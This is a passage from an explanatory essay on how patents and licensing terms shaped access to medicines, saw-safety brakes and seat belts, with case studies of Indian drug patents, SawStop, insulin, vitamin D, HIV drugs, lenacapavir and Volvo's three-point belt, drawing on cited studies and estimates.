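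Researchers also disagree about poor countries. Cockburn and colleagues got nearly the same estimate for long product patents after dropping high-income countries from the sample. According to Kyle and Qian, however, the results for poorer countries were ambiguous both in a 2014 draft of the Cockburn study and in its predecessor, Lanjouw's *Patents, Price Controls, and Access to New Drugs* (2005), which covered 68 countries.

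### Launches and coverage

A drug counts as launched even if only the rich can buy it, so a launch does not show how many people can get the drug. Drugs were launched sooner in more unequal countries, probably because a wealthy minority there could pay for them.

Suppose a drug reaches a country 4.63 years after its first sale anywhere without a patent and 3.18 years after with one, as in the uncorrected estimates for all countries. Drugs reach the market about halfway through a twenty-year patent, so exclusivity ends roughly ten years after the first sale, and coverage is the same in both cases from then on. During those ten years, the drug is on sale in the country for 5.37 years without the patent and 6.82 years with it.

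1 − 5.37 ÷ 6.82 = 0.21

The patent therefore leads to more treatment only if its higher price cuts coverage by less than 21%. With the low-income figures of 8.85 and 6.09 years, the higher price could cut coverage by as much as 71% and the patent would still lead to more treatment, because the unpatented drug would arrive so late. This assumes that nobody would launch an unpatented drug quickly, but in India generic companies often did.

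### Prices and use after patents

India did not recognise product patents on drugs from 1972 to 2005, and its companies became very good at copying. Kyle and Qian found that a drug's developer was the first to sell it in India less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% in most countries.

In *Estimating the Effects of Global Patent Protection in Pharmaceuticals*, Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia tried to predict how patents would affect this market. They used monthly Indian sales from 1999 and 2000 of fluoroquinolones, a family of antibiotics that includes ciprofloxacin, to estimate how buyers responded to each product's price. They then simulated the market without the Indian-made versions. With no price regulation, the prices of the remaining foreign products rose by 100% to 400% in the simulation.

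Even if the government had frozen prices, India would have lost about $305 million a year, or about half of its sales in 2000 of all systemic antibiotics, the wider group that includes fluoroquinolones. Most of this loss was the value to patients of products that would have disappeared. The authors think patients valued these products mainly for convenience, because Indian companies' better distribution made their drugs easier to find. Foreign companies might have expanded their distribution networks once they had patents, so the authors also calculated the loss from higher prices alone, which was about a third of their highest estimate.

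The actual price rise was far smaller. Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal (2016), in *The Market Impacts of Pharmaceutical Product Patents in Developing Countries*, followed about 1,000 drug molecules in India, a third of which had received patents by the end of 2011. Companies could not easily predict when or whether the patent office would approve an application, so the authors compared prices before and after each grant. Sales volumes barely changed, while prices rose by about 3% on average and by 6% for a group of newer drugs that American regulators had approved.

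India's law explains much of the difference between the prediction and the outcome. Chaudhuri and colleagues had removed every Indian competitor from their simulated market, but the law let a company that had invested in a drug before 2005 keep selling it if it paid a reasonable royalty. Molecules that received patents averaged 14.6 sellers in early 2006 and 14.7 in early 2011. Prices rose by about 20% for molecules that had only one seller when the patent system began, and Duggan and colleagues think this increase may be a better guide to newer drugs.

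Their study left out drugs that reached India after early 2005, for which patents could matter much more. Bayer charged about $5,600 a month for Nexavar, a drug for advanced liver and kidney cancer, and refused to license it to Natco, an Indian company. In 2012 India's patent controller found that Bayer was supplying little more than 2% of eligible patients. He issued a compulsory licence that let Natco sell the drug for about $176 a month in return for a 6% royalty to Bayer. The threat of similar orders may have kept down the prices of other drugs.

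In most other countries, few companies were ready to make copies. Kyle and Qian recorded the patent status of 716 drugs in each of 60 countries. Companies launched a drug in 60% of cases where it had a product patent in that country, and in 31% of cases where it had no patent. Product patents were mostly associated with a drug going from no sellers to one, rather than from several to one. However, companies apply for patents where they expect to make money, so some of the difference in launch rates would exist anyway.

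To better isolate the effect of patents, Kyle and Qian used the deadlines by which countries had to comply with TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's patent agreement. The same drug could qualify for a stronger patent in one country but not in another, depending on when its developer had first applied. Drugs with the stronger patents were more likely to go on sale, especially in rich countries. Patents raised prices substantially in rich countries but hardly at all, on average, in the poorest group. Few drugs that qualified under the later deadlines had reached the market by 2013, when the data end, so the results for poor countries depend on a small number of drugs. The sales data may also omit medicines that charities distribute, including many HIV drugs.

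Together, these studies suggest that a patent does the most harm where capable competitors are ready to sell, as in India, and may help where nobody would otherwise enter the market. Patent owners can sometimes avoid both high prices and the absence of a seller by licensing several generic companies. One way to do this is through a patent pool, a body that offers licenses to several holders' patents on standard terms.

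### Patents as a reward for invention

A patent may also be the reason a drug exists, because a developer who had to compete with copies from the start might never recover the cost of clinical trials. This argument is much stronger for patents in rich countries, where drug companies earn most of their money. Cockburn and colleagues expect patents in poor countries to add little to the reward for most drugs. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' simulation of Indian antibiotics with frozen prices, foreign companies would gain only $19.6 million a year from patents that cost India $305 million. Without price regulation, they would gain about $53 million.

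Patents in poor countries seem to be a weak incentive even for research on diseases found almost entirely there, which rich-country sales cannot pay for. Earlier work by Kyle and McGahan, cited by Kyle and Qian, found that stronger patents under TRIPS were associated with more research on diseases that occur worldwide, but not on those that mainly affect the poor. Other rewards may work better, such as the vouchers for faster regulatory review that the United States has given to companies that develop drugs for these diseases. A full account of how patents affect invention would also have to include the later research they discourage.

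### SawStop

The SawStop brake for table saws shows how a patent can help a product reach the market and then keep competitors out. On a table saw, the user pushes wood by hand towards a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface. Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented the brake in 1999. The saw sends a weak electrical signal through the blade, and the signal changes when the blade touches skin. A spring then drives an aluminium block into the teeth, which stops the blade almost instantly, and the blade drops below the table.

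According to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*, the saw hardly nicked a hot dog used in place of a finger in tests. The brake tends to destroy the blade, though, and replacing both takes about 15 minutes. Gass tried to license the invention to the big saw manufacturers, but they could not agree on terms. His company began selling its own saws in 2004. Without patents, it would have had less reason to go into manufacturing, because larger companies could have copied the device as soon as it proved popular.

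One of those companies, Bosch, eventually developed an alternative. Its REAXX saw also detected skin, but it pulled the blade down without damaging it. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which found in early 2017 that Bosch had infringed SawStop's patents and barred imports of the saw. Fine Homebuilding's *CPSC Proposes New Safety Rule for Tablesaws* (2017) describes the REAXX as SawStop's only competitor at the time. The two companies later reached an agreement, but Bosch never resumed American sales, according to ENR's *Trump administration drops planned consumer table saw safety rule*. Patents explain why the REAXX left the American market, but they may not be the only reason it didn't return.

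Nobody has measured how many injuries this caused. Fine Homebuilding gives an official estimate of nearly 55,000 blade injuries needing medical treatment each year in the United States. If a brake prevented 90% of them, each 1% of table-saw use that lacked a brake because of the patents would mean about 500 more injuries a year. It is hard to know how much use the patents affected, because manufacturers had turned down a licence when the brake was new, and some might have refused to fit it even for free, since it added to the cost of a saw and ruined blades.

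Regulators could have settled the matter by requiring the technology. Gass and others connected with SawStop petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission for a safety standard in April 2003, according to the commission's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). The commission proposed a rule in 2017 and revised the proposal in 2023. The 2017 version would have required saws to cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a probe, standing in for a finger, that moved towards the blade at one metre per second. This would give the saw about 3.5 thousandths of a second to react.

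The rule did not specify a design, but SawStop's patents made it hard to comply without using SawStop's technology. A commissioner who voted against the 2023 proposal noted that the petitioner held more than 100 patents and that the CPSC did not know whether it would license them, or on what terms. The commissioner warned that the rule could create a monopoly.

SawStop responded in February 2024 by offering to dedicate one important patent to the public once a rule took effect, so that anyone could use it for free. Its competitors' trade association, the Power Tool Institute, objected in *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule*, pointing to other broad patents, including one that expires in 2026 and covers using the blade's momentum to retract it. The association also noted that SawStop sued Felder in May 2024. Felder makes a saw that pulls its blade away before contact, a technology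 the commission had cited as an alternative to SawStop's. ENR reports that Felder offers it only on industrial saws costing $15,000 or more.

The commission announced in August 2025 that it was abandoning the rule. ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles* reports that the commission's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, called the change a return to "sound science and common sense", while consumer advocates warned of more amputations. The formal withdrawal, in the Federal Register (2025), took effect on 29 September 2025 and requires the commission to issue a new proposal if it wants to revive the rule. It appears not to have done so by late 2026. SawStop's offer depended on the rule, so the company never had to give up the patent.

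## Licensing on terms: insulin, vitamin D and HIV medicines

SawStop and the big saw manufacturers could not agree on a licence. When a patent owner and other companies do agree, the royalty may be the least important term. The owner can also set the product's price, inspect the factory, test every batch, limit sales to certain countries and refuse to license some companies.

### Insulin

The inventors of insulin transferred their patent to the University of Toronto for $1 each. The university then patented insulin in about 25 countries, charged a 5% royalty and chose which companies could make it. In the popular story, told by the Canadian health website Healthy Debate, the discoverers gave insulin away, and Frederick Banting said that it belonged to the world.

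In January 1922 Leonard Thompson, a young diabetic close to death, received an extract of cattle pancreas containing insulin at Toronto General Hospital and recovered his strength. Doctors then thought it unethical to patent a medicine, so the discoverers asked for advice. *Patenting in the public interest* (Cassier and Sinding, 2008) describes a reply from Edward Kendall, a chemist who had patented the thyroid hormone thyroxin and signed the patent over to the University of Minnesota. Kendall explained that Minnesota used the patent to control the manufacturer's factory, advertising and price. He advised Toronto to claim the substance as well as the process for making it. Nobody knew insulin's chemical structure, so the Toronto patent defined it by its effects on patients and laboratory animals.

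The inventors said they wanted to stop anyone else from taking out a patent and restricting production. Banting didn't want his name on a patent, and signed only because leaving out a main inventor could have invalidated the American patent.

The university was also worried about safety. Too much insulin can kill, and the strength of a company's drugs often varied from batch to batch. No government agency in North America had the power to check drugs before sale, but a patent gave the university the power to check insulin.

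The University of Toronto could not make enough insulin in its own laboratories, so in May 1922 it gave the American company Eli Lilly an exclusive one-year licence for the United States and some nearby markets. The university expected to work out mass production faster with one capable partner than with several.

Lilly soon found a better way to purify insulin. In September 1922 it applied for an American patent on the method and the purified product without telling the university, whose lawyer concluded that the claims could give Lilly a monopoly even after its exclusive licence ended. The contract required Lilly to hand over foreign patents on improvements, but not American ones. The university allied with a researcher called Shaffer, who had independently developed a similar method, and supported a rival application. In April 1923 Lilly gave its patent to the university and proposed that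 all future licensees do the same, so that no competitor could use an improvement to shut Lilly out. The university agreed, creating an early patent pool.

Lilly asked to keep its exclusive rights until January 1924, but the university refused and began licensing other companies. Lilly's early start still gave it a lasting lead in know-how, and its research director resisted sharing manufacturing details that went beyond the patent.

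The newcomers had to accept close supervision. Cassier and Sinding found that the university approved each company's scientists, inspected its plant, tested its batches and vetted its advertisements. If the university and a company disagreed about price, three auditors would decide, and the company had to accept their figure or give up the licence. The university also made insulin, so it knew what a fair price was. In 1923 it twice turned down the Digestive Ferments Company of Detroit, which already sold another pancreatic extract that patients might confuse with insulin.

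The royalty was more controversial. Britain's Medical Research Council, which took over the British patents, had licensed six companies by the spring of 1923 and tested every batch. It refused to charge royalties because patients would end up paying them. John Macleod, who ran the Toronto laboratory where insulin was discovered, admitted that the 5% royalty came to a considerable sum each year for someone with severe diabetes. The university replied that it tested insulin for free, while British companies had to pay for their tests.

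Open release would probably have brought insulin to few additional patients at first. The British scientists who visited Toronto in 1922 reported that nobody in England could make or test insulin satisfactorily from the patent alone. Lilly's year of exclusivity could have led to deaths if another American company had been ready to produce insulin, but Lilly still had batches deteriorating that November. Henry Dale, one of the British scientists, later argued that Denmark, where nobody could patent insulin, had more trouble controlling its quality. But Dale had helped design Britain's controls, and his complaint concerned a single Danish company.

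A sole producer doesn't have to charge a high price. The University of Toronto's Connaught Laboratories remained Canada's only insulin manufacturer for decades and stayed committed to the lowest possible price, according to *Couldn't live without it* (Rutty, 2008). Connaught was a public trust, so it had no shareholders to pay.

The university's control over quality depended on patents that would expire. In 1941 Congress required the US government to certify every batch of insulin. The next year Lilly stopped sending samples to Toronto, pointing out that the basic patents had run out.

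### Vitamin D

In 1924 Harry Steenbock, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, showed that ordinary foods could prevent rickets if they were exposed to ultraviolet light. The light turns a substance in the food into vitamin D, which children need to harden their bones. Girls with severe rickets could grow up with pelvises too narrow for childbirth, like the woman François Mauriceau had Hugh Chamberlen try to deliver with forceps.

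Steenbock applied for a patent, and in 1925 a group of alumni set up the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation to manage it. The foundation licensed Quaker Oats to treat breakfast cereals, drug companies to make vitamin D drops, and dairies to treat milk. It tested the products in its own laboratory and spent the royalties on research at the university. Up to this point the arrangement resembled Toronto's.

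But the foundation refused to license margarine makers. Margarine competed with butter, one of Wisconsin's main products, and Steenbock wanted to protect the state's dairy farmers. Poor families bought margarine because it was cheap, and their children were especially likely to get rickets. Unlike Toronto, which had turned companies away over quality or possible confusion, the foundation excluded a whole industry to help its competitors.

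Nobody seems to have measured how much rickets the refusal caused. It made one cheap source of vitamin D harder to provide, but margarine makers could have added the vitamin from fish-liver oil instead, and parents could give their children cod-liver oil, treated milk or more time in the sun. In 1940, by contrast, Britain required manufacturers to add vitamin D to margarine.

The foundation lost its patents after it sued a California company, Vitamin Technologists, for infringement. A federal appeals court held the patents invalid in 1943 and confirmed the result after a rehearing. The judges reasoned that sunlight had always had the same effect on food, for example when farmers dried crops outdoors. They also thought the foundation had acted against the public interest by keeping the process out of a staple food of the poor. The ruling did not rest on that criticism, so it did not oblige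 patent owners to license everyone who asks.

### HIV medicines after 2001

In 2000 a year's supply of the usual three-drug treatment for HIV cost $10,000 or more in rich countries. In February 2001 Cipla, an Indian maker of generic drugs, offered a version to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) for $350 a year, and to governments for $600. Cipla needed no licence to make it in India, which did not yet grant product patents on drugs. It could also put all three drugs in one pill, even though different companies owned the patents on them elsewhere. Brand-name companies had already begun to offer discounts in Africa, and within months some of their prices fell below $1,000.

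Governments still feared lawsuits and trade sanctions if they bought generics. In November 2001 the World Trade Organization's members adopted the Doha declaration, which said that the TRIPS agreement should not prevent countries from protecting public health. It confirmed that governments could decide for themselves when to issue a compulsory licence. It also let the poorest countries wait until 2016 before protecting drug patents, a deadline that members later extended to 2033. The declaration came nine months after Cipla's offer, so it can't have caused the first price cuts, but it reduced the legal and trade risks of buying generics.

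Patents were only part of the problem in Africa. In 2001, across 15 HIV drugs and 53 African countries, companies held patents in only 172 of the 795 possible combinations of drug and country. Some concluded that the real obstacle was lack of money. Others replied that the patents were concentrated where they mattered most, including South Africa, which had more people with HIV than any other country.

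Low prices alone did not get many people treated. At the end of 2003, almost three years after Cipla's offer, only about 400,000 people in poor and middle-income countries were taking HIV drugs, out of roughly six million who needed them. Many governments spent less than $20 a person each year on all health care, so even $350 was far too much.

The number of people on treatment rose quickly once donors began to pay. The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, started work in 2002. The following year the United States announced PEPFAR, a $15 billion, five-year AIDS programme. By the end of 2010 more than six million people in these countries were on treatment. Worldwide, treatment coverage rose from 47% in 2015 to 77% in 2023, according to MSF's *Gilead’s Voluntary License on Lenacapavir* (2025).

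A simple calculation shows how drug prices and funding worked together. Suppose clinics, tests and staff cost $300 a year per patient, on top of the drugs.

| Yearly price of drugs | People treated for $100 million a year | People treated for $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10,000 | 97,000 |
| $1,000 | 77,000 | 769,000 |
| $350 | 154,000 | 1,538,000 |

With the larger budget and the lowest price, about 1.54 million people get treatment. Of these, 1.38 million would lose it without the larger budget, and 1.44 million would lose it without the lower price. The two groups are mostly the same people, so we can't add the figures or credit either cause alone.

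The effect of generics also depends on what brand-name companies would have charged without them. If those companies had cut their prices to $1,000 anyway, generics would account for only half of the 1.54 million. But some of the discounts were probably a response to the threat of generics, which would make the effect of generics larger.

PEPFAR shows how the two causes combined. It bought mainly brand-name drugs at first, but generics rose from about 15% of its HIV drug purchases in 2005 to almost 90% by 2008, so the same money could treat many more people. Brazil was already treating about 100,000 people in 2001 without much donor money. It paid for treatment itself and made several of the drugs in state factories.

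### The Medicines Patent Pool

After India's patent law changed in 2005, Indian companies needed permission to copy many newer HIV medicines. In 2010 Unitaid, a global health agency, set up the Medicines Patent Pool to obtain that permission. The pool negotiates a licence with the patent owner and offers standard sublicences, usually with little or no royalty, to generic companies, which must meet its quality requirements. It later added drugs for hepatitis C and tuberculosis.

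In *Licensing life-saving drugs for developing countries*, Galasso and Schankerman (2024) studied whether the pool led to more licences and more drugs on sale. As they explained in a talk on the work (Galasso and Schankerman, 2022), they followed 216 products, each a particular drug at a particular strength, in more than 100 low- and middle-income countries from 2005 to 2018. They compared how licensing changed after a product joined the pool for a given country with how it changed over the same years where no pool licence applied. This removes the effects of worldwide trends and of any lasting differences between products or countries.

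Joining the pool raised the chance that at least one generic company had a licence by about 66 percentage points. That is roughly 500% above the rate outside the pool, which implies an outside rate of about 13%. The average number of licences rose by 4.6.

The pool might have chosen drugs that companies were about to license anyway. A check for this covered only 83 products on the pool's 2010 list of priorities. The pool had opened talks on all of them, but only 38.5% ever joined. Comparing the products that joined with the rest of the list gave almost the same result, a rise of about 60 points. This check accounts for the pool's choices better than for the owners' choices, because owners who agreed to join may also have been more willing to license directly.

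The countries covered by the pool's licences could also differ from the rest, since the licences tend to cover poorer countries. The study therefore used the World Bank's dividing line between lower-middle and upper-middle incomes, on the assumption that countries just above and just below it are otherwise similar. The estimated effect was 60% larger than in the main result, though the difference could be due to chance.

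The pool had a far smaller effect on actual sales, increasing the chance that a product went on sale in a country by about 40%. Most of the gap arises because a pool licence covers a long list of countries, including many where no company sees a worthwhile market, while a company negotiating its own licence usually asks for the countries where it plans to sell.

Suppose 100 countries could use a drug. Before the pool, generic companies have licences for 15 of them and sell in 10. A pool licence then covers 90 countries, and companies start selling in four more. Licensing has risen by 500% and entry by 40%. The other 76 licensed countries still have no seller, perhaps because a launch there would not cover its costs, as with many patented drugs.

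The sales data also covered only 32 countries, mostly middle-income, and most products had been in the pool for less than five years. Entry may therefore have risen more in places and years that the data did not cover. *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with a Patent Pool* (Wang, 2019) used records of public purchases instead and also found a substantial increase in the supply of generics.

Where sales did respond, volumes rose while total revenue hardly changed, so prices must have fallen. Galasso and Schankerman estimate the resulting benefit at about $27 million for 2010–18, which they call an extreme lower bound because it leaves out so many countries. Running the pool cost about $23 million from 2010 to 2015.

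### Lenacapavir

Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV for six months at a time, shows how long it can take to get from licence to sale. In one trial it prevented every infection among women and girls, and in another it cut the risk by 96% among men and gender-diverse people. Its developer, the American company Gilead, charges $28,218 a year for it in the United States.

In October 2024 Gilead announced licences for six generic companies in India, Pakistan and Egypt, without going through the pool. Gilead's *Lenacapavir License Agreement* (2024) allows them to sell the drug in 120 countries without paying a royalty. They may supply it only for preventing HIV or for treating patients who have no other options left. They must send Gilead monthly reports on what they make and who buys it, and take steps to keep the drug from reaching other markets. In return, a company that asked within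 90 days could get enough know-how to manufacture on a commercial scale, whereas Moderna's pledge not to enforce its Covid-19 vaccine patents included no such help.

The licence leaves out 26 middle-income countries. These include Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Peru, which all hosted trials of the drug. Gilead (2024) promised continued access only to people who took part in those trials. Shepherd (2024), in *Global HIV Response Demands Broader Lenacapavir Access*, objects that the deal excludes two million people living with HIV in Latin America. That figure indicates the size of the epidemic there, but not how many people would use lenacapavir, because most users would not have HIV.

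The contract bars the six companies from selling in all 26 excluded countries, including ten where MSF found no patents in force. Another company could legally sell the drug in those ten, but it would have to develop it without Gilead's instructions and make it somewhere Gilead has no patent.

Until generics arrived, the 120 countries depended on Gilead's own supply. Gilead (2025) agreed to provide enough for up to two million people over three years at no profit, and donors later raised the target to three million. Deliveries began in late 2025. By about July 2026, nine African countries had received 191,620 doses, 14% of the number planned for the year, according to aidsmap's *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges*. Nearly 66,000 people in those countries had started on the drug. Eswatini had so few doses that it reserved 10,000 for people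 due a second injection and could not offer them to new users.

*FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that more than 125,000 people in Africa had started taking lenacapavir by early November 2026. The Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026) had projected 600,000 for the year in ten countries. If the other 475,000 people would catch HIV at a rate of 2% a year without the drug, each year without it would mean about 9,500 more infections, or fewer if some of them used other preventive drugs.

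The first generic version, made by the Indian company Dr. Reddy's, reached Zambia in November 2026, according to the Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). It should cost about $40 a year. By Galasso and Schankerman's measure, all 120 countries had gained access when Gilead signed the licences, but two years later generic doses had reached only one of them.

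Letting everyone use the patents in October 2024 would probably not have brought generics to Zambia any sooner. Dr. Reddy's would still have had to do the same development work, possibly without Gilead's know-how. It also had financial and technical support from Unitaid and its partners. Open release would have made more difference in the 26 excluded countries. An earlier licence might have helped everywhere, because regulators had approved lenacapavir as an HIV treatment in 2022, but generic companies would have had to invest before anyone knew whether the drug prevented infection.

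The generic rollout could still stall for lack of the four tablets that people take when they start lenacapavir. They take two on the day of their first injection and two the next day, so that the drug reaches a protective level quickly. The HIV-prevention organisation AVAC (2025) lists the tablets' price as $15–17. Each person needs them only once, which makes them less profitable than the injections. Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) reports that one licensed company had no plans to make the tablets and another was months away from seeking approval. Gilead told Make Medicines Affordable that supplying the tablets was now up to the generic companies.

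## Free use of a patent: the three-point seat belt

Unlike Toronto and Gilead, Volvo is famous for attaching no conditions to the use of its patent, which covered the three-point seat belt. Volvo credits that decision with saving more than a million lives. The belt may well have saved that many people, but most of them would probably have lived even if Volvo had charged for the patent, because the main obstacle was getting people to wear belts.

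### Earlier belts

Seat belts existed decades before the three-point design. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a history by the German patent office (DPMA), dates the first belt patent to 1903, for a Frenchman's design with four anchor points. In 1949 the American carmaker Nash put lap belts in 40,000 cars, and many buyers asked dealers to remove them. A lap belt holds the hips but lets the head and chest swing forward into the steering wheel.

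The first widely used seat belt in Sweden came from Vattenfall, the state power board, which ran about 1,500 vehicles and was worried about accidents among its employees. According to Vattenfall, the carmakers it approached showed little interest, arguing that belts would make motorists think driving was dangerous. Two of its engineers therefore designed their own belt, a single diagonal strap across the chest, and tested it by dropping cars with dummies inside from a crane. Vattenfall began fitting the belt in 1956, and Volvo made it standard in some models in 1958. According to Volvo Cars, the belt's buckle sat level with the ribs, where it could injure soft organs in a crash.

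Others had already tried to hold both the chest and the hips. Two Americans, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, applied for a patent on a three-point belt in 1951 and received it in 1955. As the NZ Herald points out, they left the buckle in the middle, so the straps met in a Y over the wearer's body. A Swedish design of 1952, the von Döbeln belt, had a single anchor in the floor behind the seat. Volvo Cars' *Standard safety belts* explains that the anchor's low position put unnecessary stress on the body.

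In 1958 Volvo hired Nils Bohlin, who had worked on ejection seats at Saab. His American patent, *Safety belt*, describes two faults in existing belts that combined a chest strap with a hip strap. The belts passed much of the load to the seat back, which could bend forward or tear loose even in a fairly slow collision. They also pulled the wearer downwards, which compressed the spine.

Bohlin fixed all three anchors to the car itself. The strap starts behind and to one side of the shoulder, crosses the chest to the opposite hip, passes through a hoop on the buckle and returns across the hips to the floor. The chest and hip sections form a V with its point low beside the seat, so the buckle stays clear of the stomach. Because the strap is a continuous loop, the wearer can put it on with one hand.

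Volvo itself describes the belt as "geometrical perfection rather than a cutting-edge innovation". Bohlin's patent cites Griswold's, and Vattenfall maintains that Volvo built on its research. *The Seat Belt* (Andreasson and Baeckstroem, 2000), a history published by Vattenfall, lists three-point designs among the company's own work, which Vattenfall handed over to industry in 1959. Vattenfall has an interest in claiming credit, but so many people were working on the problem that somebody else would probably have produced a similar belt within a few years.

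### What Volvo did with the patent

Sources disagree about the release. Volvo did patent the belt, although the Iowa Department of Transportation (Iowa DOT, 2024) claims it never did. The Swedish patent office received Bohlin's application on 29 August 1958, and the American patent, issued on 10 July 1962, lists Volvo as the owner.

In January 2009, Volvo wrote that it had made the patent available to all carmakers "immediately". That August, in *Volvo's three-point safety belt turns 50* (Volvo Cars, 2009), it called this an "open patent", meaning that anyone could use the design for free. *Nils Bohlin*, a profile by Lemelson-MIT, an American programme that promotes invention, dates the decision to around 1963, by which time every new Volvo had front belts.

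No document from the time seems to establish the date. Bohlin's patent does not mention licensing. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction considered the story well documented, but the accounts it cited all date from 2009 or later. The site also traced a popular quotation, that the belt had "more value as a free life-saving tool" than as a source of profit, to a 2013 article on a British motoring website. A public announcement from the period, or a letter offering another carmaker free use, would be much better evidence.

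The disagreement matters little in the United States. Nobody could infringe the American patent before July 1962, so an immediate release and a release in 1963 would be at most a year and a half apart, and hardly any American cars had shoulder belts of any kind then.

### Where the million lives come from

The estimate that the belt has saved a million lives comes from Volvo. When Bohlin died in 2002, Volvo Cars put "more than a million" in the heading of its obituary and "as many as one million" in the text. In January 2009 the company wrote of "many hundreds of thousands" of lives, and seven months later of "well over one million". Volvo explained in a footnote to the later release that it based the estimate on general and in-house statistics on accidents and belt use. The company also acknowledged that nobody collects consistent figures worldwide.

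All of these statements concern lives saved by the belt. Volvo has since begun to credit those lives to the release of the patent. Volvo Cars' *A heritage of safety innovations* says the million people survived "as a result of Volvo Cars waiving its patent rights", and Volvo Cars' *Safety. For Life* also credits the company's decision to share the patent. This is a much stronger claim, because it requires that those people would have died if Volvo had enforced the patent. Other carmakers would have had to fit no belt, or a much worse one, even after the patent expired.

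### Kahane's estimates

The best evidence on when belts saved lives comes from the United States. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimated the lives saved each year by nearly all the safety equipment added to American cars and light trucks since the 1950s, including belts, airbags, stronger door locks and energy-absorbing steering columns.

To illustrate his method, suppose 1,000 unbelted drivers die in head-on collisions in cars with 1960 technology. Energy-absorbing steering columns would have cut these deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Wearing three-point belts would have prevented 42% of the remaining deaths, leaving 510, and airbags would have prevented 25.3% of those, leaving 381. Together the three devices would have saved 619 people, 369 of them through belts.

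Kahane runs this calculation backwards. He starts with the deaths that police recorded, checks what equipment each vehicle had and whether the person was belted, and removes the devices one at a time, newest first. For every 381 drivers who died despite having all three, he infers that another 619 survived because of them. The order does not change the total, but it affects how many of the lives saved are credited to each device. With the same percentages, belts would account for 420 of the 619 lives if they came before the steering column.

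| Year | Lives saved by all vehicle safety technologies | Share of potential occupant deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 115 | 0.4% |
| 1968 | 816 | 1.9% |
| 1978 | 4,040 | 10.2% |
| 1984 | 4,835 | 13.6% |
| 1988 | 11,292 | 24.7% |
| 2012 | 27,621 | 55.9% |

The yearly total did not pass 1,000 until 1969, a decade after Volvo began selling the belt. It then stalled at a little over 4,000 between 1978 and 1983, partly because fewer people were wearing belts. It rose most between 1984 and 1988, when states began requiring people to wear them. Kahane writes that the laws prompted millions of people to use belts that "had already been in their vehicles for years".

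Some of that increase reflects more driving. If safety equipment had prevented the same share of deaths in 1988 as in 1984, it would have saved about 6,200 vehicle occupants. It saved about 11,200, so better protection accounts for roughly 5,000, and most of that improvement came from more people wearing seat belts.

The dates also limit how much the patent could have mattered. American patents then lasted 17 years from the date of issue, so Bohlin's would have expired in July 1979 whatever Volvo did. By the end of that year, three-point belts and the other technologies in Kahane's series had together saved about 32,700 people, or 5% of the 613,501 they had saved by 2012.

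### Laws and habits

Seat belt coverage is the share of cars that have belts multiplied by the share of people who wear them. Free use of a patent can raise the first share. By the early 1980s nearly every American car had belts, so no change in patent terms could have raised coverage much further. But surveys found only about one driver in seven wearing them, so coverage was about 14%.

Regulators had tried to raise both numbers. From January 1968 new American cars had to have lap belts, and most also needed shoulder belts in the outer front seats. Lemelson-MIT credits this rule partly to a study of 28,000 accidents involving Volvo cars in Sweden, which found that belts cut injuries by half or more. But regulators issued the rule in February 1967, and Bohlin didn't present the study in America until that October. He can't have inspired the rule unless officials saw his results early, though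 he may have helped to defend it.

American carmakers generally met the requirement with separate lap and shoulder belts, each with its own buckle, and few people fastened the shoulder belt. The companies switched to combined belts only in the mid-1970s, after Bohlin's design had been free to use for at least a decade. Most 1974 models would not start until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated this so much that by the end of 1974 Congress had barred regulators from requiring it.

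West Germany introduced its rules one at a time, which makes their effects easier to separate. New cars had to have belts from 1974, and drivers had to wear them from 1976, but they were not fined if they didn't. Some critics objected to the loss of freedom, and others doubted that belts worked. Only about 60% of people were wearing them when a fine of 40 marks took effect in August 1984. According to DPMA, use then rose to more than 90%. The fine is the most likely cause of the increase, because the design, the cars and the legal duty stayed the same.

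In Sweden, carmakers fitted belts early without being forced to. More than three-quarters of new cars there had them by 1961, and Volvo's decision to make belts standard must have helped. But Vattenfall's diagonal belt remained the usual type in Sweden until the mid-1960s, so we can't credit all of this early adoption to Bohlin's design, let alone to the release of his patent.

### What free use contributed

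Because the patent was free to use, a carmaker could copy the belt without paying a royalty or negotiating with a competitor. This probably helped most in Europe, where companies such as Saab and Mercedes-Benz adopted three-point belts before American carmakers did.

Free use of the patent also removed a possible objection to making belts compulsory, the fear that a rule would create a monopoly. SawStop's patents raised the same fear about the American saw rule. However, the American seat belt rule of 1968 may not have depended on Volvo's decision. The patent covered a chest strap and hip strap that formed a continuous sling, so separate chest and hip belts probably did not infringe it.

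Rivals might also have copied the belt without permission. *Patent Pledges in the Automotive Industry* (Slettengren and Wenger, 2023) describes a long-standing truce in which large carmakers rarely sued one another, even over clear infringement. Most of the industry patent specialists interviewed for the paper took a negative view of more recent promises by Tesla, Ford and Toyota to share patents. They thought the promises had made no difference, partly because the legal terms were unclear. These are opinions about electric and hybrid cars, which are far harder to copy than a belt, but they suggest that announcing free use may not change what competitors do.

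By a rough calculation, if enforcing the patent from 1963 had delayed all the reductions in deaths in Kahane's series by one year, about 4,200 more Americans would have died by the end of 1979. With a two-year delay, about 8,100 more would have died. These figures are too high for the belt alone because they include every other safety technology, but they leave out deaths in other countries and in any older cars that stayed on the road after 1979 with worse belts. Even several times as many deaths would be far fewer than a million.

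A proper estimate would need records of which belt each carmaker fitted, by model and country, before and after the release. Researchers could then compare countries where Volvo held a patent with countries where it did not. Company archives might show what royalty Volvo would have charged and whether the patent had held rivals back. Researchers would also have to account for the belts carmakers would otherwise have fitted and how often people wore each type.

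### The Davy lamp

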